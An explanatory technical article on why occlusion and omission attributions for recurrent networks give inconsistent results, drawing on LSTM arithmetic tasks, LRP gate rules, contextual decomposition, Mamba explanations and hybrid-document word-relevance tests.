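# Why perturbation-based explanations of recurrent networks produce incoherent results

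## How perturbation explains a recurrent network, and what incoherent means

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model for sequences, such as the words of a review or the readings of an engine's sensors. It reads the sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary from each step to the next. These networks dominated sequence modelling for about two decades. After 2017 they were displaced by the Transformer, which processes all positions of a sequence in parallel during training. Recurrent networks are still used for sensor data and other streams. Transformers need a lot of computation for long sequences, and *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024) describes a revival of recurrent designs for that reason.

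We can't tell from a trained network's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) why it made a particular prediction. One common way to find out is to change, or perturb, the input and see how the output changes. If a network labels a review negative, and the negative score drops sharply when we delete the word "dull", then "dull" presumably mattered. Researchers call the resulting numbers an attribution, with a score for each input that measures how much it contributed to one prediction. For recurrent networks, these scores are often wrong, inconsistent or unstable. The cause may be the recurrence, what the network learned, the perturbation, or the test used to judge the scores. To tell which, we need to know something about what happens inside the network when an input is removed.

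### The recurrent update and its gates

At step $t$ the network combines the current input $x_t$, usually a vector of numbers, with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, the vector in which it carries what it has read so far:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The same function $f$ applies at every step, and the state starts at zero. After the last step, $T$, an output layer turns $h_T$ into a prediction. In the traditional version, $f$ takes a weighted sum of the input and the old state and passes it through a bounded function such as tanh. Each step therefore overwrites the whole state, so information lasts only if every later step carries it forward. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) compares this version with two newer ones.

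The two newer designs are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both add gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1. An LSTM has a separate memory cell. Its forget gate multiplies the old contents of the cell, its input gate multiplies the new content before the two are added together, and its output gate sets how much of the cell shows in the hidden state. A GRU manages with the hidden state alone:

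$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t$$

Here $\tilde{h}_t$ is the candidate for the new state and $z_t$ is the update gate. When $z_t$ is near 0, the old state passes through almost unchanged, and when it is near 1, the candidate replaces the old state. The reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. This gating lets an LSTM or a GRU retain information from an early input over many steps. The network recomputes the gates at every step from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, so removing an input can also change the gates.

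### Taking one input away

*Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) describes the general method, which is to modify part of the input, observe the output, and count that part as important if the output changes considerably. The method requires no access to the model's internals, so it applies to almost any network.

For sequences there are two basic ways to carry it out. Write $F$ for the network's output, say its score for the class "negative". Occlusion puts a neutral value $b$, the baseline value, in place of the input and leaves the length of the sequence alone:

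$$\text{occlusion}_t = F(x_1,\dots,x_T) - F(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\,b,\,x_{t+1},\dots,x_T)$$

Omission deletes the input and closes the gap:

$$\text{omission}_t = F(x_1,\dots,x_T) - F(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\,x_{t+1},\dots,x_T)$$

A word's score is the original output minus the output after the word is deleted or replaced with a baseline, usually a vector of zeros. A positive score means that the word supported the prediction, and a negative score means that it worked against it. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, use a single formula for both deletion and replacement. They remove each run of $N$ neighbouring words that contains the word in question, one run at a time, and average the changes in output.

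Researchers differ on what to use as $F$. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) defines occlusion both on the raw class score and on the probability computed from the scores. The choice can matter. With two classes and the other class's score at 0, a fall in the raw score from 10 to 8 lowers the probability by only about 0.0003. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) uses the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) measures how far the network's representation of the whole sentence moves when a word is removed, instead of using the prediction.

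Three other families of attribution are often discussed alongside these. A Shapley value is the average amount an input adds to the output when it is restored, taken over every possible order of restoring the inputs, starting from none. Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to each input, or how fast the output responds to a tiny change in that input. Surrogate methods fit a simple model, usually linear, to the network's outputs on many perturbed copies of one input sequence and use the model's coefficients as scores.

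Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that occlusion makes just one of the comparisons that a Shapley value averages, the one in which every other input is present. An exact Shapley computation needs $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ inputs, while occlusion needs only one extra run per input. On a recurrent network each run takes $T$ steps, so occlusion's total computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

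### How a change reaches the output

In a recurrent network a perturbation at step $t$ does not go straight to the output. It changes $h_t$, which changes $h_{t+1}$, and so on through every later update. For a very small change, the chain rule of calculus gives the total effect on the final state as a product of step-to-step derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

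Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio studied this product in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) because it also governs training, where it can shrink towards zero or explode. If every factor has size at most $\eta$, for some $\eta < 1$, the influence of a state on a later one falls at least as fast as $\eta$ raised to the number of steps between them.

The simplest possible case shows how strong the effect is. Take a network with one unit, no gates and no squeezing curve:

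$$h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

Every step multiplies the old state by $w$, so after ten further steps a change in $x_t$ is $w^{10}$ times its original size. That factor is about 0.001 for $w = 0.5$ and about 2.6 for $w = 1.1$, so the same input value has a negligible score in one network and a large score in the other. Both scores are correct because they reflect how much the final state depends on the input. A network can learn from distant inputs only if the factors stay close to 1, a condition that *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025) restates for recurrent networks and for networks that operate on graphs. Experiments are needed to determine how far influence fades in trained networks.

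The one-unit network also brings out a difference between occlusion and omission that the formulas hide. Give it $w = 0.5$ and the sequence 4, 0. The state is 4 after the first step and 2 after the second, so the output is 2. Occluding the second input with a zero changes nothing, and its score is 0. Deleting it leaves the sequence 4, whose output is 4, and the score is 2 − 4 = −2. The zero contributed no content, but it did take up a step, and during that step the 4 lost half its value. In general, for this network,

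$$\text{omission}_t = w^{T-t}\,\big(x_t - (1-w)\,h_{t-1}\big)$$

while occlusion with a zero baseline gives $w^{T-t}x_t$. Omission thus mixes the effect of the input with the effect of one step fewer of fading for everything before it. That may be what a user wants to know, or it may not. The two methods agree exactly only when $w = 1$ or when the state before the deleted input is zero.

Gates replace the fixed $w$ with a quantity that varies with the data. Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, works out the exact derivatives for several gated designs. With a single gate $g_t$, the new state is $g_t$ times the new content plus $1 - g_t$ times the old state. The step-to-step derivative has three parts. The first comes from the old state passing through, and the second from the new content, which depends on the old state. The third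 comes from the gate, which also depends on the old state, so a small change in that state alters how much old state and new content are mixed.

A perturbation at one step also alters how the network processes later inputs. In an extreme case, the first input acts purely as a gate on the second, and the output is $x_1 x_2$. If both inputs equal 1, the output is 1. Occluding either input reduces it to 0, so each input gets a score of 1 and the scores add up to twice the prediction they are supposed to explain. Sarpong and Commey use the same function to show what they call disagreement without error. Shapley values with a zero baseline give each input half the credit. Integrated Gradients, a gradient method that averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline to the input, also gives halves if the path starts at (0, 0), but gives 0 and 1 if it starts at (1, 0). All of these scores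 are correct, but they measure different things about a function in which neither input has any effect alone.

Gates can also erase the network's state, which *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2020) describes as a context-dependent reset of the memory trace. If an input triggers a reset, removing that input keeps the information the reset would have erased. The input's attribution then includes the effect of earlier words or readings that had no influence on the original prediction.

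Some recent designs weaken this coupling. The simplified LSTM and GRU of Feng and colleagues compute their gates from the current input only, so a perturbation at step $t$ does not change later gates in the same layer. When layers are stacked, the dependence returns because each layer's output feeds the next layer's gates.

A small change can also have a large effect if it alters where the network's state settles. Pascanu and colleagues describe the state of a recurrent network as moving, under repeated updates, towards one of several resting points, or attractors. Most small changes fade as the state settles, but one that pushes the state over the boundary between two attractors sends it towards a different one, and the difference grows over the following steps. Replacing a word vector with zeros, however, is rarely a small change, so the derivative at the original input can predict its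 effect poorly. The perturbed sequence may also be unlike anything the network met in training, in which case the output means little.

### Four senses of incoherent

People who complain that an explanation is incoherent can mean quite different things. Four meanings are worth separating, each here with an invented example.

- The attribution contradicts a known answer. A network adds up only the marked amounts in a list, and the highest score goes to an unmarked one.
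- It disagrees between like cases. Two networks with the same design and training data both predict rain, and the scores point to Tuesday's pressure in one and Friday's temperature in the other.
- It shifts after a negligible edit. Somebody replaces "film" with "movie", the prediction stays put, and the top score jumps from "dull" to "the".
- It looks random to people. In "a warm and funny film", the word with the highest score is "and".

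An attribution can do very well by the standard of negligible edits and only moderately well by the standard of like cases. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, trained LSTMs to predict how many cycles a simulated aircraft engine had left before failure, using 30-cycle windows of sensor readings. They computed occlusion scores by zeroing three consecutive readings of one sensor at a time. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the standardised readings, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.98. When they compared two LSTMs that differed only in their training seed, on the same 40 engines, the correlation was 0.56.

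The 0.56 may reflect a real difference between the two networks rather than a fault in occlusion. Networks can make similar predictions while relying on different sensors, and accurate attributions should then differ. Integrated Gradients, which does not zero individual patches, did only a little better across the two seeds, at 0.63. This suggests that the networks do differ, but two networks are a small sample, and Integrated Gradients also evaluates the network on artificial inputs, between an all-zero window and the real one.

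The same caution applies with more force to attributions that merely look odd. Arras and colleagues write that a map of scores may seem counter-intuitive either because the explanation method is bad or because the classifier does not work as expected. One of their LSTMs misclassified the sentence "it never fails to engage us". The scores, which they computed without perturbing the input, showed no sign that the network had taken "never" into account, and they suspected that the strong sentiment of "fails" had outweighed it. The network did detect the negation in the shorter "never engages us". Someone who saw only the first set of scores might have dismissed the method for ignoring an obviously important word, when the network had very likely ignored it too.

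A network can also reach the right answer from evidence that no person would cite. Poerner and colleagues found an explanation that marked the surname "Kolstad" as evidence that a newsgroup post was about electronics. The human annotator had not marked the name, but 11 of its 13 appearances in the collection are in posts from the electronics group, so it is a useful clue for a classifier. This network was convolutional, not recurrent, and the explanation again came from a method other than perturbation, but anyone judging attributions by eye faces the same problem.

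The weakest reason to call an explanation wrong is therefore that it looks random to people. Jumps in the explanation after small edits are better evidence, but they can be genuine if the edit pushed the network's state across one of the boundaries that Pascanu and colleagues describe. The most direct check is to use a task simple enough that the correct scores are known in advance, and a network shown to have learned it.

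## Adding and subtracting two numbers with a one-unit LSTM

Arras and colleagues built such a task from the adding problem, a standard test of whether a recurrent network can carry information over many steps. The network reads a sequence of numbers, only two of which matter, and has to output their sum or, in another version, the earlier number minus the later one. Anyone can work out the correct attributions for both versions without looking inside the network.

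### The input and the right answer

Each step of the sequence is a pair of numbers, exactly one of which is nonzero. A number in the top row counts, and a number in the bottom row is a distractor. Every sequence has two counting numbers at random positions and distractors everywhere else. For the subtraction 0.9 − 0.6, a five-step sequence might look like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9 & 0 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0 & 0.8 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

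The correct output is 0.3. The correct attributions, which sum to the output, are 0.9 for step 2, −0.6 for step 4 and 0 for each of the three distractors. Older versions of the problem use separate markers to show which numbers to add or subtract. Arras and colleagues left the markers out because it is unclear how much credit a marker should get.

The numbers for addition came from between 0.5 and 1 or between −1 and −0.5, and the numbers for subtraction came only from between 0.5 and 1. The training set had 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps, the validation set had 2,500 of 11 or 12 steps, and the test set had 2,500 of 13 or 14 steps. The network is about as small as an LSTM can be, with one memory cell, a linear output and 17 learned parameters.

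About half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction converged. The experiment uses 50 converged networks per task, all with a mean squared error below 0.0001 (a typical error below 0.01), including on the longer test sequences. Failure to learn the task therefore can't explain a wrong attribution.

Arras and colleagues then computed the correlation between each counting number and its score. This correlation should be −100% for the subtracted number and 100% for all others. They also computed the share of all attribution, ignoring signs, that fell on the two counting steps. The table gives averages over the 50 networks, in per cent. Its LRP rows differ only in how they treat gates, as discussed below.

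| Method | Addition: earlier number | Addition: later number | Addition: share on the two steps | Subtraction: earlier number | Subtraction: later number | Subtraction: share on the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Gradient × Input | 99.96 | 99.95 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 99.995 | 99.995 | 99.95 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
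| LRP, half to the gate | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |
| LRP, absolute values | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997 | 99.997 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |

Occlusion with a zero baseline is nearly perfect on addition, but on subtraction it assigns only 25.4% of its attribution to the two steps that matter. An even spread over 13 or 14 steps would give those two steps about 15%.

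The 99.0% correlation with the earlier number doesn't rule out a constant error, because correlation ignores any constant added to the scores. Arras and colleagues also compared the sum of the two scores with the network's output and found a mean squared difference of 0.05. Given the range of the numbers, the outputs have a mean square of about 0.042, so on average the sum was no closer to the output than zero would have been.

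### Sequences that training could not contain

Arras and colleagues tentatively suggest that, because every training example contained two counting numbers, the network "gets confused when one of these inputs is missing". In other words, occlusion produces an out-of-distribution input. We can check this by listing what occlusion does to the example.

| Step set to zero | Output that would give the right score | What is new about the sequence |
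|---|---|---|
| 0.9, the earlier counting number | −0.6 | One counting number, and a blank step |
| 0.6, the later counting number | 0.9 | One counting number, and a blank step |
| 0.7, a distractor | 0.3 | A blank step |

None of these sequences could occur in training, because each has at least one zeroed step, and every step in training contains one number with an absolute value of at least 0.5.

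The missing number can't fully explain the result, because about three quarters of the attribution falls on distractors. When occlusion zeroes a distractor, both numbers that determine the answer are still there, and the only unfamiliar input is the blank step itself. Training never determined how the gates should respond to a blank. If the blank leaves the input gate partly open, or makes the forget gate drop some of the memory, the output changes and the distractor is wrongly given a score. This mechanism is a guess, since the experiment did not record the gates, but a broader version of the paper's explanation fits the results.

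But the wider version has a problem too, because out-of-distribution inputs are not enough to spoil the scores. Occlusion worked almost perfectly on the addition networks, even though inputs with blanks and missing numbers were just as far outside what they were trained on.

One difference between the addition and subtraction networks is where zero lies relative to their training inputs. The addition networks were trained on positive and negative numbers, so zero is in the middle of their range, and a cell that adds up its inputs will add nothing for a number replaced with zero. The subtraction networks were trained only on numbers between 0.5 and 1, so zero is outside their range. With one number removed, a correct network of either kind should output something between 0.5 and 1 in size. The addition targets included values on both sides of that interval, but no subtraction target is larger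 than 0.5. Occlusion therefore works for subtraction only if the network extrapolates.

The right extrapolation isn't even obvious. A person told to subtract the later number from the earlier one, and shown only the 0.6, might reasonably answer 0.6. Occlusion would then give the 0.9 a score of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

The correlations suggest that the networks mostly did something else. Once the earlier number is zeroed, the output can't depend on it, so a 99% correlation is possible only if the output keeps falling one for one with the later number. The networks therefore went on subtracting. The problem arises when the later number is zeroed. If a network then produced the same output whatever the earlier number was, the correlation would be $-1/\sqrt{2}$, about −71%, which is close to the reported average of −69%. A network whose output had hit a ceiling would behave like this. The standard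 deviation across networks is 19 points, so they can't all have done the same thing.

Arras and colleagues emphasize that subtraction, unlike addition, requires the LSTM to use its gates to track which number came first. This is very likely part of the explanation, but the two tasks also differ in sign, and the experiment does not separate the effects of order and sign. Running occlusion on the addition of positive numbers would help separate them.

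A different perturbation would also have avoided some of the damage. Deleting a distractor's step, or swapping the distractor for another number between 0.5 and 1, produces an ordinary sequence, so the distractor will score near zero if the network is accurate. Arras and colleagues left omission out because it had done worse than occlusion in a grammar experiment by Poerner and colleagues. Researchers working on hospital records have taken the idea of realistic replacement values much further.

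Neither deletion nor replacement solves the problem for the relevant numbers. Deleting the 0.6 still leaves a sequence with only one relevant number. Replacing it with 0.8 gives a familiar sequence with output 0.1, and so a score of 0.2. That score is correct as a comparison of 0.6 with 0.8, but we wanted −0.6.

### Passing the output backwards instead

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) got the right answer from the same networks without changing the input. It starts with the output value, which it calls relevance, and passes it back through the network in shares. Where a unit adds up several weighted inputs, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it put into the sum. If unit $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij}$ and has relevance $R_j$, then

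$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by values near zero. Arras and colleagues did not need it for the arithmetic tasks and set it to 0.

The same rule covers the addition inside the LSTM's memory cell. If the cell holds 0.8, of which 0.6 was there before and 0.2 is new, three quarters of its relevance goes to the previous step and one quarter to the current input. A distractor that added nothing to the cell receives no relevance, and determining this doesn't require blanking it out.

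Gates are harder, because they multiply, and a product has no natural shares. Take a gate with value 0.9, a signal of −0.2 and a relevance of 1 to hand back. The four rules in the table above divide it like this:

- All to the signal: the gate gets 0 and the signal gets 1.
- Half to the gate: each gets 0.5.
- Proportional: each gets its own value divided by the sum of the two, so the gate gets about 1.29 and the signal −0.29.
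- Absolute values: the same with signs ignored, so the gate gets about 0.82 and the signal 0.18.

The rule that assigns all relevance to the signal passed both tests. On subtraction, its correlations were 98.5% and −99.3%, and 99.3% of the relevance fell on the two steps containing the numbers to be subtracted. The other three rules failed even on addition.

The intuition behind the winning rule is that gates control the flow of information without being information themselves. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, also give a mathematical argument. They model the relevance of the product as

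$$\hat R(z_g, z_s) = c\,\text{sigm}(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$$

where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the inputs to the gate and the signal, sigm is the gate's S-shaped sigmoid function, and $c$ is a constant. They then look for the nearest point where this is zero and expand around it. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the nearest such point keeps $z_g$ as it is and sets $z_s$ to 0. The gate's term in the expansion contains the factor $\tanh(0)$ and vanishes. The signal's term matches the whole relevance exactly if the signal uses a linear function instead of tanh. With tanh the match is only approximate.

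Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to it, also passed. The task suits such methods because the networks had learned a function that is linear in the two counting numbers, and for a linear function the derivative times the input is the right answer by definition. In the same paper's word-removal experiment on film reviews, Gradient × Input did clearly worse than LRP and occlusion, which performed about equally when the most relevant words were removed first. Arras and colleagues treat passing the arithmetic test as necessary but not sufficient.

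LRP's success also depends on how the network uses its gates. In the later chapter, Arras and colleagues report that the all-to-the-signal rule's scores get worse when the LSTM has more than one memory cell. They suspect that larger networks store the numbers' values partly in the gates, which receive no relevance under this rule. They note that the same can happen on addition when all the numbers are positive.

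The chapter has a clear example of a gate that does deserve credit. An agent moves along a line and collects coins, which pay out only if it has already picked up a moneybag. An LSTM learns to predict the final payout from the episode record. In the trained network, the moneybag opens the input gate, which lets the network count later coins. A rule that assigns all relevance to the signal credits the coins but not the moneybag, even though the payout would be zero without it. The half and proportional rules, which failed at arithmetic, both detect the moneybag. Occlusion can in principle detect it too, provided the network gives a sensible prediction for an episode with the moneybag removed.

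For this task the chapter uses a modified LSTM. It has no forget or output gate, its memory can only grow, and external input reaches the cell only through the signal. LRP is easier to apply to this network, but it explains the modified network, so anyone already using an ordinary LSTM would have to train a new one.

### Why contextual decomposition failed

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu designed for LSTMs in 2018, also leaves the input unchanged. It runs the network forwards and splits the hidden state at every step into two vectors, one for the contribution of a chosen input and one for everything else. At the last step, the output weights turn the chosen input's vector into a score. Like occlusion, the method needs a separate run for each input.

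Contextual decomposition did as well as LRP on addition. On subtraction its correlations were −25.9% and −50.0%, so its scores for the earlier number tended to move in the wrong direction. Arras and colleagues again suspect the gates. The method replaces each curved activation function with a linear approximation so that it can split a hidden state into two parts that add up, and the approximation is inaccurate when a gate is saturated (nearly fully open or shut). If a gate's input is 8, with 4 from the chosen number and 4 from the rest, either part alone would open the gate to 0.98, and together they open it to 0.9997. Since either part is almost enough without the other, no division into two additive shares describes what the gate does.

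Unlike occlusion, contextual decomposition never runs the network on unfamiliar sequences, yet it failed on subtraction after succeeding on addition. So something besides out-of-distribution inputs makes the subtraction networks hard to explain, most likely their gates. But two methods did recover the right answer from the same networks, so recurrence and gating don't make correct attribution impossible.

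### LRP on newer recurrent designs

Researchers have since extended LRP to state-space models, a newer family of recurrent designs. Mamba, the best-known of them, updates its state as follows:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The network computes the multipliers $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input, so they act as gates. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) started from Gradient × Input and checked whether each component put out as much relevance as it received. The amounts differed in the activation function, the state update, and a further gate that multiplies the output of the state-space part.

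In the state update, they treat the three multipliers as constants during the backward pass, which amounts to assigning all the relevance to the signal. At the output gate, they found that Gradient × Input counts the product twice, as occlusion did with $x_1x_2$ in the earlier example. There they assign half the relevance to each factor.

They scored the result by blanking inputs in order of relevance and tracking the class score, with higher numbers being better. On film reviews, the half rule at the output gate scored 1.978, against 1.577 when that gate received nothing. On images, the scores were 4.715 and 3.592. The half rule failed in the arithmetic experiment, but that experiment used a different kind of gate. An LSTM gate lies between 0 and 1, while Mamba's output gate has no upper limit and can carry content of its own. The special treatment of the state update mattered most, and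 without it the film-review score fell to 0.577.

*MambaLRP* compares its method with gradient methods, attention-based methods and a simpler form of LRP, but not with occlusion or Shapley values, so it does not show how well perturbation explains these models. It uses perturbation only to test the explanations. Occlusion might have done well on that test, which also works by blanking inputs. In the experiment that comes closest to having a known correct answer, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences and checked whether the most relevant tokens (words or pieces of words) were those of the passkey. They were, but this experiment did not include a perturbation method either.

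The later *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) explains a Mamba image classifier by attributing the difference between its scores for an image and a reference image. When both factors of a product change, the method splits the joint effect equally between them, so gate-like multipliers do receive relevance. On the smaller of two models, it beat MambaLRP by 4.16 to 3.88 when the test replaced pixels with the mean colour, but the lead nearly vanished when the test blurred them. Kakati and Puhan did not include occlusion either.

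They compared relevance with a perturbation inside the network by resetting one mechanism at a time to its value for the reference image and measuring how far the class score fell. The rank correlation between this fall and the mechanism's relevance was only 0.29 for the content written into the state, −0.11 for the memory carried between steps, and −0.09 for the input-dependent multipliers. The two measures diverge only when the change is large. When the reference was almost identical to the image, they agreed to within about 0.14%.

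We can't tell from this which of them is right. Resetting the memory while leaving everything else in place may put the network in a state that no real image would produce, much like the blank step in the arithmetic task. Avoiding perturbation also doesn't remove the need for a baseline. When Kakati and Puhan replaced a mean-coloured reference image with a black one, the new attributions had a rank correlation of 0.11 with the originals.

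Other recent work on Mamba also avoids perturbation. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) breaks down Mamba's computation into the influence of each token on each other token, and tests this on copying, translation and retrieval. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compares attributions with records of where people look in an image, and uses MambaLRP as its only attribution method for the Mamba model.

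There seem to be no published LRP rules for xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM. *Distil-xLSTM* (2025) describes xLSTM's two components, one with a new way of mixing memory and one that stores a matrix instead of a vector. Both have input gates, so the question of how much relevance to give a gate arises again. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say their rules should carry over to other networks with multiplicative gates, but a subtraction test on an xLSTM would be a better guide to which rule to use.

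## Deleting and blanking words in topic, sentiment and verb-number prediction

Nobody knows the correct score for every word in ordinary text, so Poerner and colleagues used tasks in which they knew roughly where the evidence should be. They checked only the highest-scoring word and counted a hit if it was in the right place. An explanation method's accuracy is the share of predictions on which it got a hit.

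### Three places to look for the evidence

For the first test, Poerner and colleagues trained networks to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative and to sort posts from 20 internet newsgroups by topic. They cut the test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences, and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. If a network assigns a hybrid document to the electronics group, the word that the explanation method scores highest should come from an electronics post.

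The second test uses 188 real posts about medicine or electronics. A person had listed the relevant words in each post, and a hit means the top-scored word is on that list. The test counts only the posts that a network classified correctly, about 140 for each network.

In the third test, a network reads a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. After "the link provided by the editor above", the verb should be singular because "link" is singular, so "link" should get the top score. The test covers about 1.4 million correct predictions.

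None of these targets is perfect. A positive review can contain a complaint, and "few" is a good clue to a plural verb even though it isn't a noun. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust comparisons between methods more than the absolute figures.

They compared five network designs on documents: a GRU, an LSTM, a quasi-GRU, a quasi-LSTM and a convolutional network. The convolutional network has no hidden state. It applies the same filters to every five-word window and keeps each filter's strongest response in the document. The quasi-GRU and quasi-LSTM carry a gated state from step to step, but compute the gates and the new content from a five-word window of the input, without using the old state. All five designs were about equally accurate on the original tasks, at 95–97% on Yelp and 70–74% on the newsgroups. The four recurrent designs also predicted verb number, with about 99% accuracy.

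### Yelp reviews and the convolutional control

The table gives the share of hits on the Yelp hybrids. With a window of three or seven words, a word's score is the average over all windows of that length that contain it. LIMSSE is a surrogate method, described below.

| Method | GRU | Quasi-GRU | LSTM | Quasi-LSTM | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, 1 word | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
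| Omission, 3 words | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Omission, 7 words | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Occlusion, 1 word | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion, 3 words | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Occlusion, 7 words | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| LRP | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| A random word | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

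A random word does well here because there are only two classes, and most sentences in a hybrid usually come from the class the network chose.

Three-word occlusion scored 0.93 on the LSTM but 0.61 on the quasi-GRU, which is worse than picking a word at random. The quasi-GRU has the simpler recurrence. Its gates don't depend on the previous state, so a blanked word can't affect gates far downstream. Deleting the same three words instead of blanking them scored 0.80, which suggests that the blanks caused much of the poor result. Three blanks fill more than half of the window from which this network computes its gates.

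Omission scored between 0.59 and 0.70 on the convolutional network, around the 0.66 of a random word. This network has no recurrent state for a deletion to disturb, so recurrence can't be the whole cause of the bad scores.

In this control, omission and occlusion have identical accuracies on the convolutional network, to two decimals, in all nine comparisons across the document tests. The match is surprising because deletion brings together words that blanking keeps apart, and it may mean that the control covers only one kind of removal. The failure is specific to Yelp. On the newsgroup hybrids, omission scored 0.76 to 0.84 on the convolutional network, compared with 0.21 for a random word.

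Having only two classes may explain the difference. Poerner and colleagues measured the change in the raw score of the predicted class, but a two-class network's decision depends only on the gap between its two scores. The network can respond to the word "delicious" by lowering the negative score and leaving the positive one alone. Deleting "delicious" then doesn't change the positive score, even if the word decided the classification. Poerner and colleagues suggest this is why LRP did comparatively badly on Yelp with three of the networks, and omission and occlusion use the same raw score. Gradient × Input on the convolutional network rose from 0.86 to 0.95 when they switched from the raw score to the probability, which reflects both classes. They did not try the switch for omission or occlusion, but part of those methods' poor Yelp results may come from using the raw score.

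### The same posts, a GRU and an LSTM

The pattern is different on the hand-marked posts, where one-word occlusion found a marked word on 77% of posts with the GRU, 49% with the quasi-GRU, 19% with the LSTM and 10% with the quasi-LSTM. It found one on 65% with the convolutional network, and choosing a word at random would succeed on 6–9%. With about 140 posts, the LSTM's figure could be off by about 7 points either way, which is much smaller than its 58-point gap to the GRU.

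For the same LSTM, LRP's top-scored word in 74% of posts was one the annotator had marked. The marked words therefore apparently mattered to the LSTM, so reliance on unmarked words probably doesn't explain occlusion's poor result. Gradient × Input did as badly as occlusion, at 14%, so whatever makes this LSTM hard to explain isn't limited to perturbation methods.

One possible explanation is saturation. A GRU's state is a weighted average of old and new content and always stays between −1 and 1. An LSTM's memory cell adds content up and can grow well beyond that range before the network applies tanh to it. Suppose a cell holds 5, of which one word contributed 1. Removing the word lowers the cell to 4, but tanh(5) is 0.9999 and tanh(4) is 0.9993, so the output barely changes. Poerner and colleagues had assumed that saturation was why gradients failed on the newsgroup LSTM, but Integrated Gradients,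 which should help with saturation, hardly improved the results.

Saturation explains at best part of these results. It fits the ranking for occlusion, where both networks with an additive cell did worse than both without one. It fits omission less well, since deleting one word gave 0.48 on both quasi-recurrent networks and 0.33 on the LSTM.

### When either of two words would do

Saturation is a special case of redundant evidence. Poerner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that perturbation can miss relevant inputs when there are more of them than the window covers.

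A hypothetical network outputs 1 if a review contains "delicious", "wonderful" or both, and 0 otherwise. Its input is "a delicious and wonderful meal".

| Words removed | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| "delicious" | 1 | 0 |
| "wonderful" | 1 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 1 |

One-word omission gives both words a score of 0, because deleting either one alone changes nothing. These scores are correct for single deletions, but they don't explain why the review counts as positive. In a real network, some irrelevant word will have a small effect of its own and will rank highest. A Shapley value, which also considers what happens when other words are missing, would give each of the two words half the credit.

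The convolutional network in the experiment is prone to this because it keeps only each filter's strongest response. When the word that produces that response is removed, the second-strongest response takes its place.

A wider window helps locate the relevant part of the sentence, but it doesn't show which words there matter. With a window of three, the only run containing both "delicious" and "wonderful" is "delicious and wonderful", and removing it lowers the output by 1. Each of its three words appears in three runs, so "and" gets the same average score, 1/3, as the two adjectives.

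This explains why window size has opposite effects in different tests. In a hybrid document, a top score on "and" still counts as a hit if "and" comes from the right sentence. Widening the occlusion window from one word to seven raised accuracy on the Yelp LSTM from 0.74 to 0.93. In the verb-number test, only the subject counts as a hit, and widening the window lowered accuracy on the GRU from 0.91 with one word to 0.74 with three and 0.64 with seven. With seven words, all four recurrent designs scored between 0.63 and 0.65, slightly worse than always choosing the last word before the verb.

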